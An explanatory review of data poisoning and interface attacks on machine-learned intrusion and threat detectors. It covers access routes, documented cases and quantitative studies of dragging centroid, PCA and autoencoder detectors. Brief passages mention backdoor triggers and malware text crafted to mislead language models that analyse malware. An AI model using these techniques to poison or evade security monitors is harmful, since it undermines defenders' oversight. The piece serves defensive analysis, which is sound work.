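# Data poisoning and API compromise in learned intrusion and threat detectors

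## What learned detectors learn from and how they are judged

Intrusion detection is the automated search for attacks in the records that computers and networks produce, such as connection logs, command histories and files. Older tools use rules that experts write by hand. To build a learned detector, engineers instead fit a statistical model to past records and use it to sort new ones. Such a detector can catch attacks that nobody has described yet, but anyone who can influence the training records also gains some influence over how it raises alerts. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately manipulates the training data or their labels so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. Attackers can also target the software connections (APIs) that deliver records to the detector and carry out its decisions. Whoever controls these connections can falsify the incoming records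 or change how the detector's decisions are carried out, without altering the model.

In signature matching, an engine such as Suricata, which inspects network traffic, compares each event with hand-written descriptions of known attacks. Signatures run fast and analysts can read them, but, as *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out, they miss attacks that nobody has written up. They are also awkward to tune. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues at Google, 2025) gives the example of a reverse shell, a command that hands control of a machine to someone elsewhere on the network. If an engineer silences a false alarm by requiring a particular redirection symbol in the command, the signature also misses reverse shells that don't use that symbol.

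An anomaly detector models normal behaviour and flags what departs from it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse a very simple version. Each event becomes a point x in a space of measurements. Training computes the average of the n training points,

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

and the detector raises an alert when the distance from a new point to c exceeds a threshold θ. Nobody has to label any attacks, though the method does assume that the training data show normal life. Newer systems draw more intricate boundaries. IDSForge fits a set of boxes to benign traffic (one might cover connections with a mean packet length of 430 to 610 bytes and 9 to 22 packets sent) and flags whatever falls outside all of them.

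A supervised classifier trains on examples labelled benign or malicious and learns whatever patterns separate the two. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies detectors of this kind, built from decision trees or neural networks. According to Fu and colleagues, supervised detectors are accurate on the attack classes in their training set but often generalise poorly to new ones. They also need a source of labels.

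### From a connection to an alert and back into training

When an office laptop connects to an outside web server, a network-monitoring tool called Zeek can log the connection in one line. The line lists the two addresses and ports, the protocol and service, the start time and duration, the packets and bytes in each direction, and one of 13 states recording whether the connection opened and closed normally. It then has to reach the detector, often through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests one program uses to read from or command another. An API that carries logs, sensor readings or other telemetry to the detector is called an ingestion interface.

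The next step turns log lines into numerical features for the model. Severi and colleagues group connections that share an internal machine and a destination port within a 30-second window, rather than scoring each connection separately. For each group, they count connections by protocol and by state, and take the sum, minimum and maximum of packets, bytes and durations. Two further features count the distinct outside addresses and destination ports for that machine in the window. Each group becomes one row of a table, and the laptop's connection contributes only a small part of its row. Anyone who can open more connections to or from the same machine during the window can increase the row's totals without altering existing log lines.

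The model gives the row a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The choice of threshold depends partly on how many alerts analysts can handle. Momeni and colleagues choose one that classifies labelled data well and would have produced a target average number of tickets a day on past logs. They recompute it after every retraining. Their system scores command lines, while Severi and colleagues use connections, but the scores lead to alerts for analysts in a similar way. Google's raw logs often reach 250 billion events a day. For reverse shells, deliberately loose matching rules let through about 70,000 of these events, and the model lets through about five. After duplicates are removed, analysts receive roughly one ticket every two days.

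Those analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews and responds to alerts. They close the ticket as a false alarm or escalate it. Software may also act, for instance by blocking a client. It does so through a control interface, an API that controls detectors, their settings or the network's devices. Administrators may well use the same interface to change the threshold or switch a detector off.

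The analyst's verdict then becomes a label in the training data. Google's pipeline retrains daily on a fixed synthetic dataset and the accumulated verdicts, with the weight of each verdict falling steadily to zero over 180 days. Momeni and colleagues concede that some verdicts mislead, since an analyst may escalate a ticket for reasons unrelated to the command that triggered it. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes another feedback loop in software that gathers an organisation's security logs in one place. Analysts add or correct labels through a dedicated interface, and a daily check measures the classifiers' accuracy on the whole labelled collection. If accuracy falls below 90%, the system trains and installs new models. It uses the same labels for training and for the check, so anyone who can enter wrong labels can corrupt both.

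Anomaly detectors have a feedback loop as well. IDSForge collects the false alarms that operators confirm. Once their rate passes a set level, it redraws its boxes to include them, which widens the range of behavior it counts as normal.

### Counting the errors

The false-positive rate is the share of benign events that a detector flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious events that it misses. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real attack. People often overlook that precision depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the detector.

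Take a network with 1,000,000 events a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector that catches 95% of the malicious events with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign events | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Precision is 95 / (95 + 1,000), or about 8.7%. More than nine in ten alerts are therefore false, even though the detector's two error rates both look acceptable.

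The argument comes from Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Writing I for an intrusive event and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives precision as

P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)].

When P(I) is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Axelsson imagined a small installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, precision drops to around 2%. Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were assumptions and called the required rate "perhaps unattainably low". Google's reverse-shell detector does far better than that rate per raw record, raising about five alerts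 from 250 billion events. But it looks for one narrow kind of attack, and the team's long-run precision figures come from tickets that analysts investigated, so attacks that never became tickets do not lower them.

In the worked example, catching all 100 malicious events would raise precision only to 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 16%. Plain accuracy is close to useless here because a program that never raises an alert correctly classifies about 99.99% of events, compared with about 99.90% for the detector in the table.

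Test data can hide this problem, because the same detector would have a precision of 99.9% on a benchmark with equal numbers of benign and malicious records. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that many studies report near-perfect results on public datasets, and warns that inflated evaluations reinforce false confidence. A buyer learns more by asking how many false alerts a day the product raises on the buyer's own traffic. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, scores detectors by the share of attacks they find before exceeding a fixed daily limit on false positives. In a simulated corporate network, hand-written signatures found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. With a limit of 100 a day, they found 1%.

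### Why the model needs retraining, and who that lets in

Error rates measured when a detector is installed become outdated. Concept drift occurs when ordinary changes in the monitored system, such as new services, new habits and rebuilt infrastructure, make an old model less accurate. Attackers also adopt new tools as these appear, and Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* that attackers change their tactics because security operations centers (SOCs) track them.

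The decay can be quick. *DRIFT* (2026) tests three supervised detectors of machine-generated domain names, which malware can use to reach its controllers, and finds that they degrade rapidly within a year or two of the data they trained on. Yearly retraining helps only for a short while. Unfamiliar harmless software can upset a detector too. Canale tested a malware classifier that flagged 0.09% of benign files built with programming tools it knew from training, and 29.9% of benign files built with a set of tools it had never seen. Even a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% in the worked example would mean some 5,000 false alerts a day and a precision of about 1.9%, with no attacker involved. (Poisoning can push the same rate up on purpose.)

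Google's team compared a model trained once with one retrained daily, on a year of distinct command lines. The fixed model found 43 attacks and raised 107 false alarms. The retrained model found those 43 and ten more, with 30 false alarms, which raised precision from 29% to 64%. For an operator, this is a strong argument for retraining, and it probably outweighs any abstract worry about poisoning.

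Retraining nevertheless lets outsiders influence a detector. As early as 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues pointed out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that an adversary can shape the updates of a detector that keeps learning, and that gradual shaping may be hard to notice. Kloft and Laskov describe the outsider's access in terms of file permissions. An outsider usually lacks "write" permission to change existing training records, but has "append" permission, because sending traffic to a monitored server adds new ones. Severi and colleagues give their attacker the same limits.

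An automatic retraining loop can also install a worse model without any outside interference. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that such loops tend to merge: whether the traffic has changed, and whether the newly trained model is better than the one in service. A drift alarm shows only that the traffic has changed, yet replacing the model affects the detection of every later attack. In practice the risk from ordinary drift may be modest. Updating looked harmful in some of the study's controlled set-ups, but in thirteen replays of real traffic in time order, always installing the new model never did worse than never updating. However, the study concerns drift, and a loop that copes well with drift may still fail against someone who chooses the new data.

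### Attacks on the training and attacks on the trained model

Evasion means changing an attack so that an already trained detector misses it, while poisoning means tampering with the data or labels the detector learns from. A spammer who disguises the words in an advertisement is evading the spam filter. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who poisons the filter. Before sending the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", the spammer sends harmless mail with the same words in another order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two messages apart, so training on the harmless one makes it more likely to pass the advertisement. The scheme fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign starts.

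A backdoor is a learned association that makes the model give an output chosen by the attacker whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. The attacker needs access both during training, to put the trigger in the training data, and later, to include it in the attack itself.

The scheme that most later work builds on comes from the two papers by Barreno and colleagues. It asks whether the attacker influences training (a causative attack) or only exploits the finished model (an exploratory one), and whether the aim is missed attacks (a violation of integrity) or false alarms (a violation of availability). For a network intrusion detector the combinations look like this:

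| | Aim: missed attacks (integrity) | Aim: false alarms (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| During training (causative) | Feed in traffic that resembles a planned intrusion, so that the retrained model accepts it | Feed in traffic that makes the retrained model reject legitimate connections |
| During use (exploratory) | Disguise an intrusion as normal traffic | Send junk that sets off alerts |

The third distinction, which applies to all four cells, is how specific the attack is. A targeted attack concerns one intrusion, person or service, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them, and there are many degrees in between. For example, a merchant who wants a detector to block customers of one competitor's web shop is seeking a targeted availability attack.

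The meanings of "integrity" and "availability" have changed over time. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined availability attacks as those that cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable; the 2010 version ties the term mostly to false positives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) now defines an integrity violation as forcing a model to make predictions that serve the adversary's objective, and an availability breakdown as disrupting other people's timely and reliable access to the service. Under those definitions, the merchant's scheme looks more like an integrity violation. Anyone comparing two audit reports should check which definitions each one uses.

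Attacks on the interfaces only partly fit the scheme. A forged record sent through the ingestion interface is causative if it ends up in the training set and exploratory if the detector only scores it. A command sent through the control interface to raise the threshold or mute an alert does not exploit learning, and NIST leaves attacks on the platforms around a model to the traditional classifications of computer security. The operator may see the same missed intrusion in every case and cannot tell from the miss alone whether the training data, the feed or a setting was at fault.

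## Who can write to the training data, and has anyone done it?

An operator who suspects that bad training data caused a missed intrusion needs to know who could have introduced it. One way to find out is to trace each kind of record in the current model's training set back to its source, noting every program that stores, filters or labels it on the way. Labels need to be traced separately, because the person who supplies a file often doesn't decide whether it is labeled malicious. For each route, the operator writes down whether an attacker could only add records or also change existing ones, what access that would take, and who would notice.

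Attackers can usually add training data much more easily than they can change existing data. Kloft and Laskov distinguish the two as "append" and "write" permission. Outsiders can add malware samples as well as traffic, since *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* mentions web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines) that collect malware for training. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) suggest enforcing the distinction by having the labelling system cryptographically sign each record together with its label, so that a later change to either invalidates the signature. An attacker then has to plant a misleading record before labelling or corrupt the labelling itself, perhaps by getting a job as a labeller. Both attacks affect only new data, so the operator can go back to an earlier copy.

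Someone who can only add records may still be able to change much of the training data. Severi and colleagues use 30-second windows, which come to 2,880 a day, so an outsider who opens one connection to a public server in each window alters all of that day's rows for the port. Similarly, if a detector trains on a rolling set of the last 30 days' records, an outsider needs only 30 days to affect every day in the set.

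### What each route allows

Anyone with an internet connection can add connection records for a public server by sending it traffic, and few people would notice, because analysts review alerts, not ordinary traffic. Someone with a stolen key to the ingestion interface can add records without sending the server any traffic.

Changing stored logs requires an administrator's account on the log server or an exploitable flaw in the server. The equivalent store in a factory or waterworks is the historian, a database of sensor readings and equipment commands over time. Sensors and controllers add to it, and engineers may have permission to correct faulty readings by hand, so a historian can easily have more legitimate editors than a log server.

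An attacker who uses analysts' feedback can change the labels in the training data but not the records. This normally requires an analyst's account. But if employees can release blocked files themselves, and the detector treats each release as a benign label, any employee's account may be enough.

Malware classifiers have a more public source of labels. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues note that these classifiers rely heavily on antivirus verdicts, with sites such as VirusTotal as the trusted source. Outsiders can upload files to these sites and influence the verdicts through label spoofing. Shared threat feeds, which list addresses, domains or files that other organisations consider malicious, carry a related risk if a training pipeline turns each entry into a label. The owner of a falsely listed address will probably be the first to notice the entry.

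Federated training lets several organisations build one model while keeping their records private. Each organisation trains on its own records and sends a coordinator only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. If the coordinator weights five organisations equally, an attacker who controls one of them supplies a fifth of each round's changes. The coordinator can compare the five sets of changes but can't inspect the records behind them.

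Some public datasets consist only of web links, so an outsider who can't edit the published copy may still be able to change the data it links to. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes an exercise in which researchers found that the domains behind some links had expired and were for sale. A buyer could replace the content at those links, and ten popular datasets had enough domains available for a poisoning attack.

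Pre-trained models have the same problem with names. In a 2025 exercise that MITRE also describes, researchers at the security group Unit 42 re-registered deleted account names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and published replacements under the old model names. Software that still used the old name downloaded the replacement.

### The list for one organisation

A hypothetical water company has 600 employees, two security analysts and one treatment plant. Its network anomaly detector retrains every week on 30 days of traffic, leaves out addresses on an industry threat feed, and shares parameter changes with four neighbouring utilities. A second anomaly detector learns the plant's normal operation from a year of historian records. A supervised classifier checks files. It starts from a downloaded model and retrains every month on a public malware dataset, antivirus labels and the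 company's own verdicts.

| Route | Add or change? | Access it takes | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the public website | Add | An internet connection | Probably nobody, unless the volume jumps |
| Stored connection logs | Change, delete | Administrator's account on the log server | An administrator who compares them with a separate copy |
| Historian records | Add from any connected device; change with an engineer's account | A foothold in the plant network, or a contractor's remote login | Plant operators, if readings contradict what they see on site |
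| Verdicts and quarantine releases | Add or change labels | An analyst's account for verdicts; any employee's for releases | The analysts, if they review a sample |
| Antivirus labels | Add files and influence their labels | The ability to upload files to a scanning site | Antivirus companies, perhaps |
| Threat feed | Add entries | Membership, or a member's stolen key | The owner of a wrongly listed address |
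| Federated training | Add one partner's changes each round | Control of that partner's training server | The coordinator, if one contribution stands out |
| Public malware dataset | Change | The publisher's account, or a lapsed domain that the dataset links to | Other users who kept an older copy |
| Pre-trained model | Change | The publisher's account, a lapsed account name, or the company's own model store | Whoever checks the file's fingerprint before loading it |

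People outside the company are best placed to notice poisoning in the antivirus labels, the feed, the federated updates and the public dataset. The company can ask them what they check, ideally before signing a contract, but it can't do the checking itself.

### The documented cases

The July 2026 version of ATLAS contains 68 case studies, of which MITRE classes 18 as incidents and 50 as exercises. Two of the incidents involve attackers corrupting training data, and one of these concerns malware detection. The other is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from coordinated users in March 2016 and went offline within a day.

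In a case that MITRE dates to 2020, McAfee researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples shared between 74% and 98% of their code and all had the same compile time. The researchers concluded that the uploader had turned one original into many variants using metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. Most of the variants would not run, yet several antivirus companies began to classify them as that ransomware.

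MITRE names no culprit and gives no references. It asserts that the variants poisoned the dataset behind the companies' models, but it does not identify a model that trained on them or report any rise in errors. The uploader may have wanted to pollute the labels, or may only have been testing how much a file can change before antivirus products stop recognizing it. Labeling a broken copy of ransomware as ransomware is only a minor error, so any harm would have come from what the models learned about the junk code.

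Google's account of Gmail gives better evidence of intent. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary. There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers didn't need to break in. They needed only accounts, which Bursztein says are sold on a busy black market. He doesn't say whether any of the attempts worked, how many accounts took part, or how Google told malicious reports from mistaken ones. A spam filter is not an intrusion detector, but a detector that learns from employees' quarantine releases accepts much the same kind of report.

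MITRE classes the third case as an exercise, although Trend Micro, the security company that contributed the study to ATLAS, announced it as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack" on a model in the cloud. Trend Micro's researchers had found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, the stores from which servers download packaged software, and 70% of them let outsiders upload as well as download. The packages contained 1,453 AI models. According to PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, which reproduces the steps of the ATLAS entry, the researchers downloaded over 20,000 packages, and the later steps describe only how an adversary could alter a model and upload it under its original name. This would tamper with a finished model without touching any training data. The date is also unclear, because MITRE gives September 2023 while Trend Micro calls its count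 of registries double the 2023 figure. The study does show that many organisations had left their registries open to uploads by outsiders, probably without realising it.

Seven of the ATLAS incidents date from 2025 or 2026, and none involves poisoning a detector's training data, though a few come close. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker control of the computer when someone loaded them, so the attack used pre-trained models to deliver ordinary malware. In June 2025 Check Point Research found malware containing text meant to mislead language models that analyse malware. This is evasion, and it failed on the models the researchers tried.

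In July 2025, Amazon took ten days to notice a malicious change to the code of its programming assistant. Someone used a poorly restricted access token to add destructive instructions on 13 July. Amazon released the altered version on 17 July and identified the problem on 23 July. Only a syntax error had kept the instructions from running. The water company's network detector would have time to retrain at least once in ten days.

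### How realistic is the threat?

The sceptics' argument is largely economic. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) contends that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, which is rarely a mathematical attack on a model. Gradients show how a model's output responds to small changes in its input, and many published attacks depend on them. The paper quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asks why anyone should prioritise such attacks when so many simpler ones already get past detection. It also reports that, of the 88 papers on attacking or defending learned models at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks and 89% tested only neural networks.

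Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for real cases. In slides from 2023, they report that the AI Incident Database contained no incident stemming from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model. A security company gave them data from its phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training set. In a small number of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they concede in their closing slide, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

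Sceptics also doubt that attackers have the access they need. Apruzzese and colleagues describe "invisible" systems, whose ordinary users may never learn whether the model reacted to them, when, or why. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this point to network intrusion detectors, which don't take queries from outsiders. Grosse and colleagues raise a similar objection about poisoning in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), arguing that access to training data is often restricted and that researchers tend to assume attackers can alter an impractically large share of it.

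Practitioners mostly seem unconcerned. Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of them about countermeasures in 2022, and Apruzzese and colleagues summarise the general response as "Why do so?" In an earlier survey of 28 companies, however, most participants worried chiefly about poisoning, though they didn't know how to respond to attacks on their models. Such surveys measure concern, and people who have never looked for poisoned data can't report finding any. The questionnaire for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) included an implausible threat, training data that delete the model, apparently as a check on the answers.

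Raff and colleagues go furthest in discounting the risk of poisoning. They define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and put the probability of poisoning at about zero whether the attacker knows everything about the model or almost nothing. They concede that the cost would be large, so their conclusion depends entirely on the probability, which they set by judgement. They searched for real poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge and found none, partly because of where they looked and what they excluded. They left out ATLAS cases that relied only on human effort, such as Tay, and cases without a detailed account elsewhere, a description that fits the VirusTotal case. The Gmail attempts are not in ATLAS at all.

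Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies concern evasion, and measures that stop evasion do not always stop poisoning. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, makes this argument about a model in the company's anti-spam system. Outsiders can't interact with the model directly, which makes evasion difficult, so the company considers poisoning far more dangerous. Strangers can still influence a hidden model if it learns from mail or traffic they send.

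Hiding the model makes poisoning harder, since a spammer who can't see the filter's scores has to guess whether the false reports are having any effect. That may be why the known cases are large and clumsy, or it may be that only such cases are discovered. McAfee noticed a surge of files with identical compile times, but a few dozen varied files spread over a year would hardly have stood out. This isn't evidence that subtle attacks have happened, because the argument would be just as plausible if nobody had ever tried one.

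The sceptics argue persuasively that an intruder who can rewrite a log archive has little reason to poison it and wait for the next retraining, because that intruder can often switch off the detector or take what they came for. The exception is an intruder who expects to lose access and wants to come back, which is presumably why MITRE lists poisoned training data among the ways to keep a foothold. The sceptics' case is weaker for routes that are open to strangers, since spammers repeatedly tried one at scale against one of the world's largest mail services. ATLAS records no poisoning incident for network intrusion detectors, so the danger there is an inference from related systems and laboratory work.

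### Ranking the routes

Probability times cost would be the natural way to rank the routes, but nobody has good figures for the probability. The access a route requires is a reasonable substitute. The water company can first sort its list into three groups:

- **Open to strangers:** website traffic and antivirus labels.
- **One ordinary account or partner:** quarantine releases, the threat feed, federated training and new historian readings.
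- **Privileged access:** stored logs, analysts' verdicts, changes to old historian records, the public dataset and the pre-trained model.

Within each group, it then estimates the share of the training data that one attacker could supply before anybody checks. Suppose the network detector summarises traffic in 30-second windows and trains on 2 million rows. An outsider who keeps touching one port of the website for 30 days can alter 86,400 rows, or 4.3%. If employees' releases normally supply 300 benign labels a month, a hijacked account that adds 30 false ones controls 9% of the new total. Thirty files uploaded to a scanning site would disappear among the millions that an antivirus company may train on, so that route takes bulk, as in the VirusTotal case. On these figures the quarantine releases deserve attention before the antivirus labels, even though they require a stolen password. (The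 share is only a guide to the damage, which also depends on the model and on which records the attacker picks.)

Finally, a route moves up the ranking if nobody would notice its misuse, or if the company has no clean copy to restore. It moves down if an attacker with the same access could reach the same goal more easily by other means, as is usual with an administrator's account.

The groups have to reflect how the systems are set up today, even where that differs from the design documents. The pre-trained model belongs in the privileged-access group only while the publisher still owns its account name and the company's registry rejects uploads from strangers. Seven in ten of the exposed registries in Trend Micro's sample accepted such uploads.

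## Testing how far a model of normal behaviour can be shifted

An outsider who can alter 4.3% of the water company's training rows may do a lot of damage or hardly any, depending on how the detector turns those rows into a model of normal behaviour. For most detectors, only an experiment can show how much. The exception is the centroid detector from the first section, whose model is simple enough to calculate exact limits on what poisoning can achieve, since it consists only of a centre and a fixed alert distance, the radius r.

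### Dragging the centre

Suppose an intruder plans an attack that the detector would represent as a point A, outside the radius. The intruder can't edit the stored data, and a new record far from the centre would raise an alert and be kept out of the training data. The intruder therefore submits a harmless record just inside the radius, on the side facing A, which the detector accepts as normal. When the detector retrains, that record moves the centre, and with it the accepted region, slightly towards A. The next record can then lie a little closer to A, and after enough rounds A falls inside the radius.

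Kloft and Laskov prove that a poison point moves the centre furthest towards the attack point A when it lies where the line from the current centre to A crosses the edge of the accepted region. They measure progress as D, the distance the centre has moved towards A divided by the radius r. An attack three radii from the original centre therefore needs D = 2 before the detector accepts it.

How many points this takes depends on whether the detector forgets. If it keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the one before. Starting from n original points, the k-th poison point moves the centre by 1/(n + k) of a radius, so after i of them

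D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Turned round, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. If the detector instead keeps a window of fixed size n and drops an old point for every new one, each poison point moves the centre by a full 1/n, and

D = i/n.

For n = 1,000 the two rules give these numbers of poison points:

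| Shift needed (radii) | All data kept | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | about 19,086 | 3,000 |

A long memory helps a great deal against attacks that are far from normal behaviour, but it hardly helps when they are close to it. It also stops the detector from following concept drift, which is why operators use windows of recent data.

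The formula for the fixed window is exact if the detector updates its average without storing individual points. If the detector drops stored points at random, the formula holds on average. Kloft and Laskov treat dropping the oldest point as essentially equivalent. They had more hope for a rule that drops the stored point most similar to the new one, since this should preserve the variety of the data. But in simulations the shift still grew linearly, and when the data had many features it grew faster than under the simpler rules.

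### When benign records pull back

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Normally other people's traffic keeps arriving too, and it drags the centre back towards where it started. Let v be the attacker's fraction of the new data. With a fixed window, an arriving poison point moves the centre forward by 1/n, and an arriving benign point moves it back by D/n on average. The expected movement per arrival is

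[v − (1 − v)D] / n,

which reaches zero at D = v/(1 − v). The expected shift creeps up towards that value and never exceeds it. At v = 5% the ceiling is 0.05/0.95, or 0.053 radii, however long the attacker persists. With n = 1,000, the centre covers about 61% of that distance in the first 1,000 arrivals and 94% in the first 3,000. The window size does not appear in the ceiling, so a larger window only delays the shift. To move the centre by two radii, the attacker would have to supply two-thirds of all new data.

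An attack can succeed with a shift much smaller than two radii. Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on 2,950 recorded web requests and on exploits of 20 kinds from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing defences, describing each request by the three-byte sequences it contains. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the edge of normal traffic. By the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For the exploit that needed 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, so the formula's limit held and was close to the true threshold. If the water company used a centroid detector, its outsider with 4.3% of the traffic could shift the centre by at most 0.045 radii, slightly less than the 0.058 needed for the nearest exploit in the web test.

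The ceiling depends on some generous assumptions, including that benign traffic does not drift, the radius stays fixed, and every benign point lies within the original radius. The analysis also assumes that the attacker knows the model exactly, which makes the result more conservative. The least realistic assumption, which Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial", is that the detector keeps accepting every benign point for training, even after the centre has moved away from it. In practice, the filter that keeps out blatant poison will also reject benign points that now fall outside the shifted radius. Those points no longer pull the centre back, so the shift can accelerate.

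Their main theorem deals with this case. The detector now trains only on points inside its current radius, but the operator also sets a cap, α, on the false-positive rate. If the shifted model would flag more than that share of benign points, the operator restores a safe version and switches off updating. Assuming also that benign points are spread symmetrically around the original centre, the ceiling becomes

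[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)].

With v = 5%, a cap of 0.5% raises the ceiling from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, which is about the distance of the nearest exploit. A cap of 2.5% raises it to 0.080. For this to work, the operator needs a reliable estimate of the false-positive rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, perhaps for a day, until there is enough to make one.

### Tilting a model of network traffic

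Few detectors in use today rely on a single centre. On a large network most links get busier at the same hours, and a detector can learn such patterns with principal component analysis (PCA). From past measurements, PCA finds the weighted combination of links that varies most, then the combination that varies most at right angles to the first, and so on. The first few combinations, called principal components, usually capture most of the ordinary variation. The detector describes each new set of measurements using only those components and looks at what is left over. If y holds the measurements, with their averages subtracted, and the columns of P are the chosen components, the remainder is

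y − PPᵀy,

and the detector raises an alert when its squared length passes a limit. If two links normally rise and fall together, for instance, a jump on both leaves a small remainder and a jump on one leaves a large one.

PCA components follow the directions of greatest variance in the traffic, so an attacker can shift them by adding variance. Extra traffic that switches at random between zero and θ, with equal probability, raises the average by θ/2 and the variance by θ²/4. Doubling θ doubles the extra volume but quadruples the added variance. If the attacker adds enough of this traffic along one route, a component tilts towards that route, and a later flood of traffic there looks like ordinary variation.

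Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tried this on measurements from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. The data gave five-minute averages for 54 links, and the detector kept four principal components. The simulated attacker controlled one site and spent a week adding useless traffic, or chaff, to the flow from there to another site. The detector trained on that week's data, and the next week the attacker flooded the same flow in a denial-of-service attack.

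After clean training, the detector missed 4% of the floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links along the route doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The added traffic worked better when the attacker sent more of it while the site was already busy. A slower attack did more damage. When the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection, because each retraining made the next increase look more normal. Keeping more than four components did not solve the problem.

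The attacker in this test needed control of a site on the backbone, which few intruders have, and the detector still caught three in four floods after one week of 10% chaff. However, a network operator might attribute 10% more traffic on a handful of links to a new customer.

### Falsifying a sensor in a plant

Physics links the readings from an industrial plant, which makes poisoning harder. For example, if a tank's reported level falls while water flows in and none flows out, something is wrong. Detectors for such plants often use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The detector raises an alert when the reconstruction error stays above a threshold for several readings in a row.

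Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found these detectors robust to poisoning, but Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, poisoned them in most of their tests. In both studies, the attacker falsifies a sensor's readings before they reach the plant's controller, so the controller and the detector receive the same false value. For example, if the readings show a low level in a full tank, the controller will keep filling it until it overflows. To hide the attack, the attacker first reports slightly wrong levels and lets the detector retrain on them, then gradually increases the error.

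The attacker must satisfy several constraints at once. Only readings that raise no alert enter the training data, so each false reading has to pass the current model. The retrained model must also avoid false alarms on normal data, because operators would notice a burst of them. The detector examines overlapping sequences of readings, so an altered value affects every sequence that contains it and has to fit with the values before and after it. It also has to fit with the unaltered readings from neighbouring sensors.

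Kravchik and Shabtai took ten attacks from SWaT, a dataset recorded at a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. They could hide only four through poisoning, and only after making those attacks smaller. Adding two related sensors to the model defeated the poisoning for three of the four. The fourth had stayed under the alert threshold even without poisoning, and they could no longer hide it once they lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1. They concluded that the detector resisted all ten.

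Two years later, Kravchik and colleagues tested seven of the same attacks against models with three or four signals, of which only one was falsified. When the detector processed sequences of two readings, the simpler of their two poisoning methods hid all seven attacks. With sequences of 10, 20 or 30 readings, it hid six. For three of the seven attacks, they had already lowered the threshold to 0.1.

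Differences in the set-up probably explain part of the reversal. Most of the attacks in the earlier study pushed the sensor beyond any value in the training data. In both studies' experiments with artificial signals, false values outside the normal range were harder to hide than false values within it. The later study recreated the attacks by altering stretches of normal data, because the researchers didn't know the true readings during the recorded attacks. It also scaled the data differently and used a slightly different network. Even so, the claim that physics alone protects such detectors looks too strong.

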